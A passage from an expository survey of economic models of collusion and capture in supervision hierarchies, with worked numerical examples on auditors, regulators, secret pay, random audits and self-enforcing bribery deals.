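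If the firm looks efficient, the odds that it is efficient are 2 to 1, so the last unit ordered from an inefficient firm should be worth 4 and the order is 6. If the firm looks inefficient, the odds are 1 to 2 and the order is 7.5. Without a supervisor, the order would be 7. An efficient firm produces 9 units in every case, and its rent is 6 if it looks efficient and 7.5 if it looks inefficient. It therefore gains 1.5 if the supervisor reports that it looks inefficient rather than efficient.

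If the supervisor knew the firm's cost, she would be of no use to the principal. She and the firm would act as one party and always choose the report that earned them the most in total. The principal would learn nothing from their report about the signal and would go back to ordering 7 units.

Because she does not know the cost, the principal can make her bet on her own report:

| Supervisor reports | Firm turns out to be | Units | Firm's rent | Supervisor's pay |
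|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks efficient | Efficient | 9 | 6 | +1.5 |
| Looks efficient | Inefficient | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| Looks inefficient | Efficient | 9 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Looks inefficient | Inefficient | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |

A supervisor who has seen "looks efficient" wins 1.5 with probability 2/3 and loses 3 with probability 1/3, so she breaks even on average. Had she seen the opposite signal, she would lose 1.5 on average from the same bet, so she has no reason to raise a false alarm.

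Now suppose the two can collude when the firm looks efficient. If it really is efficient, a false report that it looks inefficient would raise its rent by 1.5, but the supervisor would lose her 1.5, so they would have no net gain to share.

The supervisor gains nothing on average from a side contract that has her lie for an inefficient firm. When the firm is inefficient, an honest report costs her 3 and a false one costs her nothing, while the firm earns no rent in either case. But she has only the firm's word that it is inefficient. Suppose the side contract promises that she will report "looks inefficient" whenever the firm tells her that its costs are high. The principal would then order 7.5 units from such a firm instead of 6. An efficient firm could now earn 7.5 by falsely telling her that its costs are high, so she would have to pay it an extra 1.5 to tell her the truth. She would save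 3 with probability 1/3 and pay 1.5 with probability 2/3, and both come to 1 on average.

The supervisor thus has the same problem with the firm as the principal has. She must leave it a rent to learn its cost, and that expense stops her from always choosing the report that would pay the pair most. (A principal can also create such ignorance deliberately, as the next section explains.)

The argument depends on the supervisor keeping to the side contract. Once a firm has admitted that it is inefficient, she would like to change her report, and if she could, the obstacle would disappear. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues assume that she cannot, and call this commitment crucial. They defend binding side contracts as the worst case for the principal, but here a binding contract also holds the supervisor to terms she would later like to drop.

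### What the supervisor costs

In the example, the supervisor's average pay is zero and the principal does as well as if it had seen the signal itself, so the threat of collusion does not reduce the principal's payoff. This holds whenever the supervisor is risk-neutral and her signal leaves some doubt about the firm.

The result holds only if she is willing to accept a loss of 3 when an honest report turns out to be misleading. Laffont and Tirole excluded such penalties by requiring that the agency always receive at least its ordinary salary. The penalties also grow quickly as the signal becomes more accurate. If the signal were right 99 times in 100, a firm that looked efficient would almost never turn out to be inefficient. The penalty for that rare case would have to be about 790 to balance the rewards, while the principal's total gain from the firm in this example is about 36.

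A supervisor who dislikes risk needs extra pay to take the bet, so the principal makes the bet smaller. It can do this only by reducing the firm's stake, which requires bringing the two orders closer together. Suppose the supervisor would pay about 0.44 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 3. With a signal that is right two times out of three, the orders become 6.4 and 7.3 instead of 6 and 7.5, and her pay is +0.87 or −1.48 instead of +1.5 or −3. The more she dislikes risk, the closer both orders come to 7, the order the principal would place without her. A contract that barely responds to the supervisor's report may therefore be a defence against collusion.

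### How much she should know

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a better-informed agency is always worth more. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that this is not always true when the supervisor is risk-averse and has soft information. The next table continues the example with the same risk aversion and shows how much a supervisor adds to the principal's surplus, which is 32.5 without one.

| How often the signal is right | Gain from an honest supervisor | Gain from a supervisor who can collude |
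|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 67% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 1.75 | 0.26 |
| 95% | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 3.55 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 3.75 | 0 |

A signal that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the supervisor learns nothing useful from it. If the signal is always right, she knows the firm's costs exactly. She can pay the firm just enough to cover them and keep the rest, as if she owned the factory, so the principal again faces a single party with private information.

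When the signal is informative but imperfect, making it more accurate helps the principal learn about the firm. It also helps the supervisor, who then doesn't have to leave the firm as much rent, so collusion becomes cheaper. The second effect dominates when the signal is nearly perfect. The principal would like to recover the supervisor's rewards by penalizing her when she is wrong. But she is so rarely wrong that each penalty would have to be huge, and a risk-averse supervisor would demand too much compensation for accepting it.

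The peak is at around 90% only because of the numbers in this example. In general, the best accuracy lies somewhere between ignorance and full knowledge, and the gain falls very steeply just before accuracy becomes perfect. A principal choosing between two corruptible inspectors may therefore do better with the one who knows the firm less well. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues note that Laffont and Meleu obtained a similar result in 1997 for supervisors with hard evidence, in a model that takes the costs of colluding as given.

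### Leaving the firm to the supervisor

The third main result of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues is that the principal does exactly as well by contracting with the supervisor alone as under the best contract with both her and the firm. The principal pays the supervisor for the output and leaves her to hire the firm, as a homeowner leaves a general contractor to hire the electrician. The result is surprising because it puts the colluding parties in charge of their own arrangements.

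For the risk-neutral supervisor in the example, the principal can post three prices: 16.5 for nine units, 15 for seven and a half, and 9 for six. Once the supervisor has signed, she must deliver one of these orders. If the firm looks efficient, she plans to deliver nine units if it is efficient and six if it is not. An efficient firm costs her 15 (9 for production and a rent of 6), so she keeps 1.5. An inefficient firm costs her 12, so she loses 3. She would gain or lose the same amounts under the direct contracts. If the firm looks inefficient, she plans to deliver nine units or seven and a half, and she breaks even.

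A principal who gives up direct contact with the firm can no longer decide what the firm earns if it rejects a side contract. In this model the principal loses nothing by this, because it wants that fallback to be as low as possible, and a supervisor who hires the firm herself will keep it low for her own profit. If the principal instead guaranteed an efficient firm 7.5 whatever the signal, the supervisor would no longer have to raise that firm's rent when she lied about an inefficient one, so lying would cost her nothing. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues list conditions that would favour direct contracts, such as side contracts that are hard to enforce, or a firm that can bargain with the supervisor over its subcontract.

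Celik (2009), in *Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision*, reached the opposite conclusion by changing what the supervisor knows. The firm has one of three cost levels instead of two, and the supervisor's signal rules some of them out. Under a standard condition on how likely each cost level is, a principal who deals only with the supervisor does worse than one who has no supervisor. A principal who contracts with both the supervisor and the firm does better than one who has no supervisor. According to Celik's 2004 working paper of the same title, the principal benefits from being able to change what the firm gives up by colluding, and can do this only when it deals with the firm. In the working paper, society as a whole may lose even when the principal gains.

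The two results do not contradict each other, since they describe different kinds of knowledge. In the earlier model either type of firm can produce either signal, so the supervisor is never certain which type it faces. But the case for delegation is fragile. *Consulting collusive experts* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2020) allows many cost levels and many kinds of signal, and also lets the supervisor and firm decide together whether to take part. Delegation is then never worthwhile. In the example, if the pair could agree in advance to stay out, they would not sign up to deliver six units for 9 when they cost 12. The principal could no longer use losses in bad cases to recover what it pays in good ones, and would have to cover the supervisor's profit on top of the firm's.

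Which assumption fits depends on when the expert and the agent meet. An auditor assigned to an unfamiliar company has to accept the job before any collusion can start. A rating agency and a borrower, or a board director and a chief executive, may know each other long before that. Even then, Mookherjee and colleagues find that the principal usually benefits from consulting the expert, as long as it also deals with the agent directly. The principal does not benefit when it must buy all or nothing, because it cannot adjust the quantity to the expert's advice. They also find that the principal is worse off if the expert cares about the agent's welfare, even though such an expert would charge the agent less.

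### When the firm writes the report

The supervisor in all these models has at least seen something of her own. Many regulators depend instead on studies that the industry sends them. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, argue that such a regulator can serve the firm without receiving anything from it. (An overseer that relies on an AI system's account of its own work has a similar problem, which a later section takes up.)

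In one model, the regulator can carry out an expensive study of the firm's costs. The legislature can tell that it has received a study, but not how accurate it is or who carried it out, so it pays the regulator the cost of a study on delivery. The firm offers the regulator a less accurate study for free, and the regulator passes it on and keeps the money. Because each acts in its own interest, they need no side contract or trust, and the firm makes no payment to the regulator that an investigator could find.

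Suppose in the earlier example that the regulator's own study is right 80% of the time and costs 0.05. The legislature then orders 4 units from an inefficient firm if the study points to efficiency and 7.75 otherwise. An efficient firm earns 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7.75 = 4.75 on average. If the firm can substitute a study that is right only 60% of the time without the legislature noticing, it earns 5.5 on average.

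In this model, the firm's study is noisy but not slanted. An efficient firm profits whenever the legislature mistakes it for an inefficient one, and noise makes that mistake more common. *Soft regulatory capture* (Pflüger, 2020) describes a more extreme version, published by Agrell and Gautier in 2017, in which the firm sometimes hands over a report that contains no information.

Any information reduces the firm's rent, so the firm would send nothing if it were the only possible source. It sends its study to keep the regulator from carrying out a better one. The legislature must therefore keep paying for a study that the regulator does not perform, because otherwise the firm would stop sending its own.

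A legislature that understands this can do without the regulator, accept the firm's study and discount it, or pay the regulator for being right. It can tell whether a study was right from the contract the firm later chooses. If the firm's study is right 60% of the time, the regulator can raise its chance of being right by 20 percentage points, to 80%, by doing its own study. A reward of 0.25 for a correct report therefore covers the study's cost of 0.05. The legislature pays the reward 80% of the time, or 0.20 on average, while the better study is worth 0.56.

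If the firm's study is right 75% of the time, the regulator's effort adds only 5 percentage points. The reward would have to be 1 and would cost 0.80 on average, more than the better study is worth. The legislature does better if it tolerates soft capture. It then gets a study worth 0.33 and pays the regulator 0.05. These figures assume that bribery is impossible. If the firm could also bribe the regulator not to investigate, the reward would have to be even higher, and tolerating soft capture would be more attractive.

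A firm that can choose the quality of its study will make it just good enough for the legislature to tolerate, which in the example means right about 70% of the time. If the regulator could produce a study that was right 85% of the time at the same cost, the firm would have to supply one that was right about 78% of the time. Expertise inside the agency therefore improves the information the legislature receives, even if the agency never uses that expertise. This implies that cutting a regulator's technical staff because industry already supplies the data would make those data worse. Keeping experts in the agency is also more practical than pay for correct reports, which few public agencies could introduce.

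Agrell and Gautier support the model with cases. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration relied heavily on standards written by trade and professional associations. Between 1971 and 2004, the workforce it covered doubled to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. When it regulated vinyl chloride in 1974, it used industry consultants' estimate that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. Sweden's energy regulator adopted service-quality rules that the electricity industry's association had written. When Parliament pressed for independent rules, the regulator's 2005 proposal kept much of the structure and many of the amounts from the industry's rules.

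In these cases, regulators used the industry's information, which was badly wrong in the vinyl chloride case. But that error was biased in the industry's favour, which is not the kind of error in the model. The cases also don't establish that the regulators could have produced better information with the money they had. An agency that passes on industry figures to save itself work looks much like one that cannot afford to produce its own, but only the first is captured in Agrell and Gautier's sense.

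## More supervisors, divided supervisors and secret pay

If a bribe is worth as much to an official as it costs the company, the legislature must pay her the company's entire rent to keep her honest, so it gains nothing from her work. But it can also send someone to check her, divide her job between officials who do not share what they learn, or hide her pay from the company.

### An outsider nobody can bribe

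*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) studies shareholders who rely on auditors to learn what a manager knows. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are costly but never collude. Under the best contract, shareholders may then send external auditors at random.

The electricity company shows why an occasional audit can be enough to prevent bribery. The job costs 80 or 100, with equal probability. Suppose the official always finds proof when it costs 80 and finds nothing when it costs 100. After a report of "nothing found", the legislature sends an external auditor 40% of the time. If the auditor discovers that the official hid proof, the company receives only 80 and the official loses her position, which is worth 30 to her. A bribe therefore protects the company's extra 20 only 60% of the time, so the company will pay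 at most 12. An official who takes the bribe has a 40% chance of losing 30, so she wants at least 12, which leaves the two with nothing to gain from a deal.

An honest official reports "nothing found" half the time, so the external auditor checks 20% of cases. The alternative is to pay the official 20 in the half of cases where she has proof. External audits are therefore cheaper if each costs less than 50. If only one company in ten were efficient, that limit would fall to about 5.6, because most audits would follow honest reports and the official would rarely earn a reward anyway.

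Heavier punishment for the manager has a limited benefit because a manager who faces a fine as well as the loss of his rent will pay an internal auditor more for her silence. Keeping her honest then costs more. Kofman and Lawarrée find that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishments have no limit and audits are free.

External audits also have a credibility problem. If the threat of an audit works, the official tells the truth and the auditor never finds anything, so the legislature would like to cancel the audit and save the money. Once the company and the official expect that, bribery becomes profitable again. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) study a principal who cannot commit in advance to auditing. They find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be completely useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud, and that this creates a demand for independent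 external auditors.

Some internal auditors are honest too, but the principal may not know which ones. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) point out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* that a principal who wants to prevent all bribery has to reward honest and dishonest auditors alike. If bribes lose half their value, a reward of 10 stops every official from hiding proof, and the legislature keeps 10 of the 20 it recovers. If it offers no reward, it keeps the full 20 when the official is honest and nothing when she is not. It should therefore tolerate some bribery if more than half of its officials are honest. Tolerating bribes never helps in Laffont and Tirole's model, but it can help here because the reward would also go to officials who would have refused the bribe.

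### When the second auditor takes bribes too

An incorruptible auditor may not be available. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, give the example of the US Internal Revenue Service. In 1990 a congressional committee investigated bribery and cover-ups by the agency's senior managers. The law does not let the agency show tax returns to anyone outside the Treasury, so any second auditor has to come from the same organisation as the first. If she needs a third auditor to watch her because she might also be corrupt, the third needs a fourth for the same reason.

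The principal can discourage collusion by sending both auditors at once and having them police each other. Suppose each finds proof that the company's cost is low. If their reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it, and the principal rewards her and punishes the other. The company has a rent of 20 to protect and must bribe both, so it can offer each at most 10. Let the reward be 12 and the punishment 15. The table shows what each auditor gains or loses, with the first auditor's result first.

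| | Second reports the proof | Second hides it |
|---|---|---|
| First reports the proof | 0, 0 | 12, −5 |
| First hides it | −5, 12 | 10, 10 |

Each auditor does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Both would prefer to hide the proof and keep 10 each, but neither can trust the other to do so. This is a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the principal. The principal pays no reward when both report honestly, so the scheme costs only the second auditor's salary. It works only if the auditors cannot talk to each other, and it is weaker if the same two meet repeatedly.

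Doubling the number of auditors is expensive, though. Kofman and Lawarrée show that when the second auditor is sent only half the time to save money, even the heaviest punishment can fail to make up for the missed audits.

Suppose a second auditor is sent half the time after a report of "nothing found", and neither auditor knows whether she is first or second. If each expects the other to take bribes, neither expects to be exposed, so the threat of punishment does not deter them. An auditor who takes a bribe gives up only the chance of a reward for exposing a colleague. Each auditor sent to the company has a one-in-three chance of being second, so even a reward of 20 is worth only about 6.7 to her, and a bribe of about that size is enough. The company pays one and a half bribes on average, so it spends about 10 to protect 20. Honest reporting is also a stable outcome, but the company and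 both auditors prefer the corrupt one.

Telling the auditors whether they are first or second does not prevent collusion. If the reward is 18, the second auditor demands 18 to stay silent. The first knows that the company will pay this, so she will stay silent for almost nothing. The company still gains from paying both.

The solution is to tell the second auditor her position only some of the time, and never to tell the company whether she knows. Suppose she learns it half the time. An informed second auditor knows that the first has lied, so she refuses any bribe below the reward of 18. The company cannot tell which auditors are informed. If it offers every auditor 18, it pays 27 on average to protect a rent of 20. If it offers less, it meets an informed auditor a quarter of the time and loses the rent, so it can afford at most 12 per bribe.

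The punishment now matters because the auditor might suffer it. An uninformed auditor who accepts gives up 3.6 in expected reward and has a 20% chance of being punished. If the punishment is equivalent to losing 50, she wants at least 13.6, which is more than the company can afford. Any punishment above 42 has the same effect.

In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the failure of simpler schemes depends on a limit on the reward, and they do not claim that it is general. They set the limit at the company's rent because a larger reward would tempt the company and an auditor to stage a discovery and share the proceeds. They also assume that both auditors always find the truth and can prove it. If an honest auditor could miss something, a difference between two reports would not show that anyone had lied.

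A principal might compare two agents instead of two auditors. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) shows that if two agents have perfectly correlated private information, a similar prisoner's dilemma can make both report truthfully without leaving them any rent. This is of little use with a natural monopoly such as an electricity network, because the legislature would have to pay for a second network to learn the cost of the first.

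### Regulators who do not compare notes

Two auditors who look for the same evidence duplicate each other's work. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) consider splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators, none of them benevolent. In their model, the regulators make the corrupt offers and the firm accepts or refuses. Separation helps when each regulator makes a *safe* offer, one the firm will accept whatever its characteristics.

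In an invented example, one regulator examines the company's fuel costs and another its maintenance costs, and the company is efficient at both. The company earns a rent of 20 if neither regulator reports evidence, 12 if one does, and zero if both do. The first regulator's silence is worth 8 to the company if the second reports nothing, and 12 if the second reports evidence. The company knows what both have found, but each regulator knows only her own findings.

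The first regulator can ask for 8, and the company will agree whether or not the second regulator has evidence. If she asks for 12, the company will agree only if the second regulator also has evidence. A regulator who would ask for 8 will not collude if the legislature pays her 8 for her evidence. When both have evidence, the legislature pays 16 in total. A single regulator with both pieces of evidence could sell her silence for 20, so the legislature would have to pay her 20. Separating the regulators saves the legislature 4 because two pieces of evidence are worth more to one seller than to two sellers who cannot coordinate.

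The weak point is the assumption that regulators make the safe offer. A regulator who asks for 12 and is refused could still report her evidence and collect her 8. She would then have nothing to lose by asking for more, and the legislature would have to pay each regulator 12, for a total of 24, which is more than a single regulator would cost. Separation therefore works only if asking for too much is risky, for instance because an offended company might denounce the regulator. If the second regulator has evidence half the time, asking for 12 gains the first regulator 4 in half the cases, so an expected loss of more than 4 after a refusal would deter her. Laffont and Martimort state that their result holds for different preferences of the firm and different timings, as long as the offers are safe.

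Separating the regulators also does little good if the company organises the collusion and can approach both of them. It could offer each regulator 9, which both would accept, and so pay 18 to protect 20.

### Pay that the plant cannot see

Separate regulators are weaker partners in collusion because each lacks information that the firm has. Laffont and Martimort had studied this kind of obstacle more generally in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997). When colluders keep secrets from each other, they may fail to agree on a deal that would benefit them both. A principal can exploit this by giving the supervisor a secret, which it can easily do by hiding her pay from the firm.

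*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang 2017, published as an article in 2018) applies the idea to wrongdoing such as illegal dumping. A plant gains π by dumping its waste. If an inspector who sees the dumping reports it, the plant pays a penalty k, which is larger than π. She can instead destroy the evidence in exchange for a bribe. The environmental agency discovers a false report with probability q and fires her, but can no longer punish the plant. Her wage w is what she earns above her next-best job, so she loses w if she is fired.

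An inspector who takes a bribe loses qw on average, and she accepts any bribe larger than that. If the plant knows her wage, it offers her just over qw and keeps π − qw from dumping. To stop it, the agency must pay a wage of

w = π/q.

Suppose the plant gains π = 40 from dumping, the penalty is k = 100, and q = 0.2. The wage then has to be 200, five times the plant's gain. If bribery were impossible, the agency would not need to pay anything extra, because the inspector would have no reason to lie. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change the wage, because a plant that knows what bribe would keep the inspector silent never pays the penalty.

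Now suppose the agency pays 200 to 40% of its inspectors and nothing extra to the other 60%, and the plant cannot tell them apart. A tiny bribe satisfies the low-paid inspectors, but 40% of the time the plant meets a high-paid one and pays the penalty, so its expected gain is 40 − 0.4 × 100 = 0. A bribe of 40 would satisfy every inspector but use up the whole gain. The plant therefore gains nothing by dumping, and the average wage is 80.

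This lottery deters intermediate bribes more than it needs to. If the plant offers a bribe b, it gains π − k when the inspector refuses and π − b when she accepts. Dumping does not pay as long as

probability of acceptance ≤ (k − π)/(k − b).

| Bribe just above | Inspectors who accept earn up to | Acceptance with two wage levels | Highest acceptance that still deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
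| 10 | 50 | 60% | 67% |
| 20 | 100 | 60% | 75% |
| 30 | 150 | 60% | 86% |
| 40 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

The agency can therefore cut some of the high wages until the plant gains exactly nothing from any bribe between 0 and 40. In the best lottery, the share of inspectors who earn w or less is

F(w) = (k − π)/(k − qw), for w between 0 and π/q.

Still, 60% earn nothing extra, but the rest now have wages spread between 0 and 200. The average wage is

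(π/q) × [1 − ((k − π)/π) × ln(k/(k − π))],

which comes to about 47 in the example. With secret wages, a heavier penalty also becomes useful. If k rises to 200, the two-level lottery costs 40 on average and the best lottery about 21, while the fixed wage is still 200.

The figure of 200 is so high partly because the wage does not depend on what the inspector reports. In an online appendix, Ortner and Chassang let the agency pay more for a report of dumping. Under their conditions, the cheapest fixed scheme in the example pays about 111 for such a report, 89 for a clean report and nothing if the agency discovers a lie. A larger bonus would lead inspectors to accuse clean plants. When nobody dumps, this scheme costs 89 instead of 200, and two secret pay levels would still cut that by 60%, to about 36.

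Secret pay works only if inspectors can't prove what they earn. If they could, the plant would offer highly paid inspectors a bribe of 40 and the others almost nothing. With two wage levels, it would then gain an average of 24 from dumping. Unproven claims about pay are less of a problem because low-paid inspectors would also claim to be highly paid.

Unequal pay for the same work may seem unfair, so Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely the agency checks each inspector. In the example, everyone could earn 80. The agency would then recheck 40% of inspectors half the time and never recheck the others. The average wage and the average number of rechecks would be the same as in the two-level lottery, and honest inspectors would all earn the same. (A later section covers field tests of how auditors respond to pay and rechecks.)

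Undercover work has a similar effect. In an operation called Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who could not tell police from inspectors had to offer a bribe large enough for either to accept, or risk arrest.

The timing of the bribe matters a lot. The lottery works because the plant has already dumped its waste when it meets the inspector, so a refusal leads to a penalty. If the plant can negotiate before dumping, it can respond to a refusal by not dumping. In the appendix, secret pay still saves money in this case, but the best scheme doesn't prevent all wrongdoing. For example, the agency could pay 180 to nine inspectors out of ten and nothing extra to the tenth. The average wage would fall from 200 to 162, but the plant would dump whenever it met the tenth inspector. Secret pay therefore suits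 inspectors who rotate among many sites better than those who stay at one plant for years.

### When random pay backfires

So far the inspectors have differed only in pay. Real inspectors also differ in how much they would hate to take a bribe, and a plant cannot see that either. The agency already benefits from this uncertainty, and adding more uncertainty can make matters worse.

Suppose all inspectors earn the same wage and 50% of them would accept the plant's bribe. The agency then raises the wage of half the inspectors and cuts the wage of the other half by the same amount. If acceptance falls to 30% among the better paid and rises to 90% among the others, the average rises to 60% and the plant benefits. If acceptance instead falls to 20% among the better paid and rises to only 60% among the others, the average falls to 40% and the agency benefits.

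Which of these happens depends on how scruples vary among inspectors. If strong scruples are more common than weak ones, a pay cut makes many inspectors willing to take a bribe, while a rise of the same size deters fewer. In the opposite case, random pay works. Ortner and Chassang prove that random pay is best if the distribution of scruples is concave over the range from zero to the penalty, and that fixed pay is best if it is convex. They also show, without needing to know the whole distribution, that some randomness helps if the plant's best bribe under a fixed wage is at most half the penalty. For many common distributions of scruples, this is more likely when the agency has little money for wages.

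An agency rarely knows how inspectors' scruples vary or what bribes plants offer. It knows how many offences its inspectors report, but that total is a poor guide to crime because it depends on both how many plants offend and how often inspectors refuse bribes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants dump waste and inspectors refuse 30% of the bribes, which produces 30 reports. After a change in inspectors' pay, reports fall to 20. Perhaps only 50 plants now dump and inspectors refuse 40% of the bribes, or perhaps 200 plants dump and inspectors refuse only 10%. Ortner and Chassang show that reports and crime can move in any combination of directions.

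Comparing inspectors on different wages solves the problem. Plants cannot see the wages, so they dump equally often and offer the same bribes whichever inspector they get. If better-paid inspectors report more offences, it must be because they refuse more bribes.

Suppose most inspectors earn 100 and report 3 offences per hundred visits. A few earn 50 and report 2, and a few earn 150 and report 7. Moving two inspectors from 100 to 50 and 150 leaves the wage bill unchanged and raises their average from 3 to 4.5. This small move toward unequal pay would reduce dumping. If inspectors on 100 reported 6 offences instead, the same move would lower the average, and the agency should make pay more equal.

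More reports are a good sign here because plants have not yet changed their behaviour, so the increase reflects how the inspectors responded. When inspectors refuse more bribes, dumping becomes less profitable, and fewer plants will dump once they notice. Total reports may then fall, and a politician who saw only the later total could conclude that the inspectors had become lazy. An agency that pays all its inspectors the same wage can change the pay of a few as an experiment and read the results without waiting for plants to adjust.

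The method is valid only for small changes, and the agency has to let plants adjust to each change before it evaluates the next. The method also assumes that the new pay scheme affects an inspector only through her own incentives. If inspectors resented the lottery and became more willing as a group to take bribes, the comparison would mislead the agency.

### A coin that only the official sees

Ortner and Chassang's agency controls the inspector's pay but not what the plant gains from dumping. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2020) shows that a principal that also pays the agent can eliminate the loss from collusion. It can achieve anything it could if the supervisor's information were public, even when only the supervisor and the agent have that information and the two can collude. On average, it pays the supervisor nothing beyond her ordinary salary.

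Their method works for the electricity company. The official and the company both know whether the job costs 80 or 100, and the legislature asks each of them. It also tosses a coin and shows the result only to the official. The coin determines extra payments, which come on top of the usual 80 or 100:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "80" | Company +21, official −10.5 | Company −21, official +10.5 |
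| Both answer "100" | Company −21, official +10.5 | Company +21, official −10.5 |

Both pay a large penalty if their answers differ, so neither will lie alone. If both are honest, the extra payments average zero for each.

Suppose the job costs 80 and the company wants both to answer "100", which would raise its usual payment by 20. If the coin shows heads, the lie earns the official 21, so she would tell it without being paid by the company. But the company would lose 42 in extra payments to gain 20. If the coin shows tails, the lie costs the official 21 and earns the company 62, so they should be able to make a deal.

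The company does not know which side came up. If it offers less than 21, only an official who has seen heads will accept, and the company will lose money. If it offers more than 21, the official will accept in either case, but the lie is then worth only 20 to the company on average. The company therefore cannot profit from any bribe. Von Negenborn and Pollrich compare this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which a buyer who offers a low price gets only bad cars. Similarly, the official most willing to collude is the one the company should avoid.

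In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, a perfectly informed supervisor is useless. Von Negenborn and Pollrich show that this is because the model restricts the principal to contracts without secret draws. With their scheme, such a supervisor is as useful as public information.

The legislature has to toss the coin honestly and keep the result secret. It has good reason to keep the secret, because a company that knew the coin showed tails could safely pay a bribe. Honest tossing is harder to guarantee. If 80% of companies are efficient, heads costs the legislature 6.3 on average and tails earns it 6.3, so it would like to choose tails every time, and the company would soon guess this. Von Negenborn and Pollrich solve the problem by lowering the official's basic pay by 6.3 after heads and raising it by 6.3 after tails, so the legislature no longer cares which side comes up.

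A more serious limitation is the assumption that bribes cannot depend on what the legislature eventually pays. If the official and the company could settle the bribe after receiving their payments, those payments would reveal the coin toss, and the two could agree to lie only when it suited them both. Von Negenborn and Pollrich call this assumption crucial. They consider it reasonable when the payments are part of a larger sum, such as a salary that covers many tasks, or when the reward is a better chance of promotion. But a regulated company with published accounts could more easily show what it received.

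The scheme also takes money from people who answer honestly. If the official cannot bear a loss, the principal can make her bonuses very rare, but the company's penalties must then be very large. If neither can bear losses, von Negenborn and Pollrich have no general solution. They also do not rule out other stable outcomes in which the official and the company collude. Even where everyone can pay, a legislature would struggle to defend taking 21 million from a truthful company because of a secret coin toss.

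Milder forms of the same uncertainty already exist. Von Negenborn and Pollrich mention audits in the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, where the audited organisation does not know whether the visit is routine or was prompted by something suspicious in its figures.

### Chains of monitors

Some recent research on whom to trust as a monitor leaves out side contracts. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, study a team whose members do related technical work, such as engineers who maintain parts of the same software. The head of the team understands one part well. Each member can judge the neighbouring parts, but only after doing her own work. The agents choose whether to work or shirk and make no payments to each other.

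The head pays a member when her finding agrees with someone else's. Findings about tasks a distance d apart agree with probability

1/2 + (1/2)e^(−λd),

where λ measures how quickly tasks become unrelated. Someone who shirks agrees by luck half the time. If work costs c, the bonus for agreement must be at least 2c × e^(λd), and the average payment is c(1 + e^(λd)).

Suppose work costs 1 and e^(λd) doubles with each step away from the head's own task. Anna is one step away and Ben is two. If the head checks both against her own finding, Anna costs 3 on average and Ben costs 5. If she checks Anna against her own finding and Ben against Anna's, each costs 3. The cheapest arrangement is therefore a chain in which each person's finding checks the next person's.

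Anna's pay does not depend on Ben's finding, even though his finding is evidence about her work. Ichihashi and colleagues require a contract under which everyone will work whatever they believe about the others. If Anna and Ben checked each other, each might shirk because they expected the other to. Baliga's scheme has a similar weakness. Ichihashi and colleagues also cite Pei and Strulovici (2025), who show that schemes that pay for agreement can fail when people's preferences differ slightly from what the designer assumed.

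The chain gives the head a reason to assign tasks close to her own expertise, where checking is easy, and to neglect unfamiliar ones. Secret assignments reduce this problem. The head usually gives people very different tasks, but occasionally she gives two of them nearly the same task and a large bonus if they agree. Nobody knows whether a colleague has a similar task, so everyone has a reason to work. As in von Negenborn and Pollrich's scheme, a rare, secret bonus has the same effect as a large regular one.

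Side payments would make the chain in the example fail. Ben earns a bonus of 4 when his finding agrees with Anna's. If he works, he agrees with her 75% of the time and keeps 2 on average after the cost of his effort. If he copies her finding instead, he always agrees and keeps 4. Anna loses nothing by telling him what she found, because her own pay depends only on the head's finding, so she could sell him the answer for up to 2. The head would then pay both of them for only one independent finding.

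## Payment by jobs, favours and threats

In the last example, Anna can sell Ben her finding only if she trusts him to pay, because no court would make him. The electricity company and its official have the same problem. If the company agrees to pay her after she hides her proof, it can refuse once she has hidden it. If it pays in advance, she can keep the money and report the proof anyway. Laffont and Tirole set this problem aside by assuming that side contracts are binding. Later economists asked what could make both sides keep such a deal without a court, and what a company might use instead of cash.

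### A deal that enforces itself

The prospect of more deals is one reason for the company to keep its promise to pay. Suppose that in half of all years the official finds proof that the job costs 80, and the company gains 20 each time she hides it. The company promises to pay her every time, and she will never hide anything again if it breaks its word. If the company values next year's money at 80% of this year's, it can credibly promise up to about 13.3 each time. Breaking that promise would save 13.3 now but cost an average of 3.3 in every later year, and those losses are also worth 13.3 today. If the company valued next year's money at only half of this year's, it could credibly promise only about 6.7.

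If a court could enforce the deal, the company could promise the full 20. The legislature can therefore offer a smaller reward and still prevent an unwritten deal, as it can when the transfer cost is high.

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) presents a model in which capture comes entirely from such repeated dealings. It provides a foundation for the transfer cost, which earlier models had assumed, and links that cost to the rules of the regulatory institution. The legislature plans the firm's output in advance but cannot commit to the regulator's future pay. As *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) describes the result, output moves further from the efficient level over time. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature distorts its contracts to reduce the firm's stake. An ageing agency seems to need more of this protection, so it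 could look rigid and wasteful even though nobody in it has taken anything.

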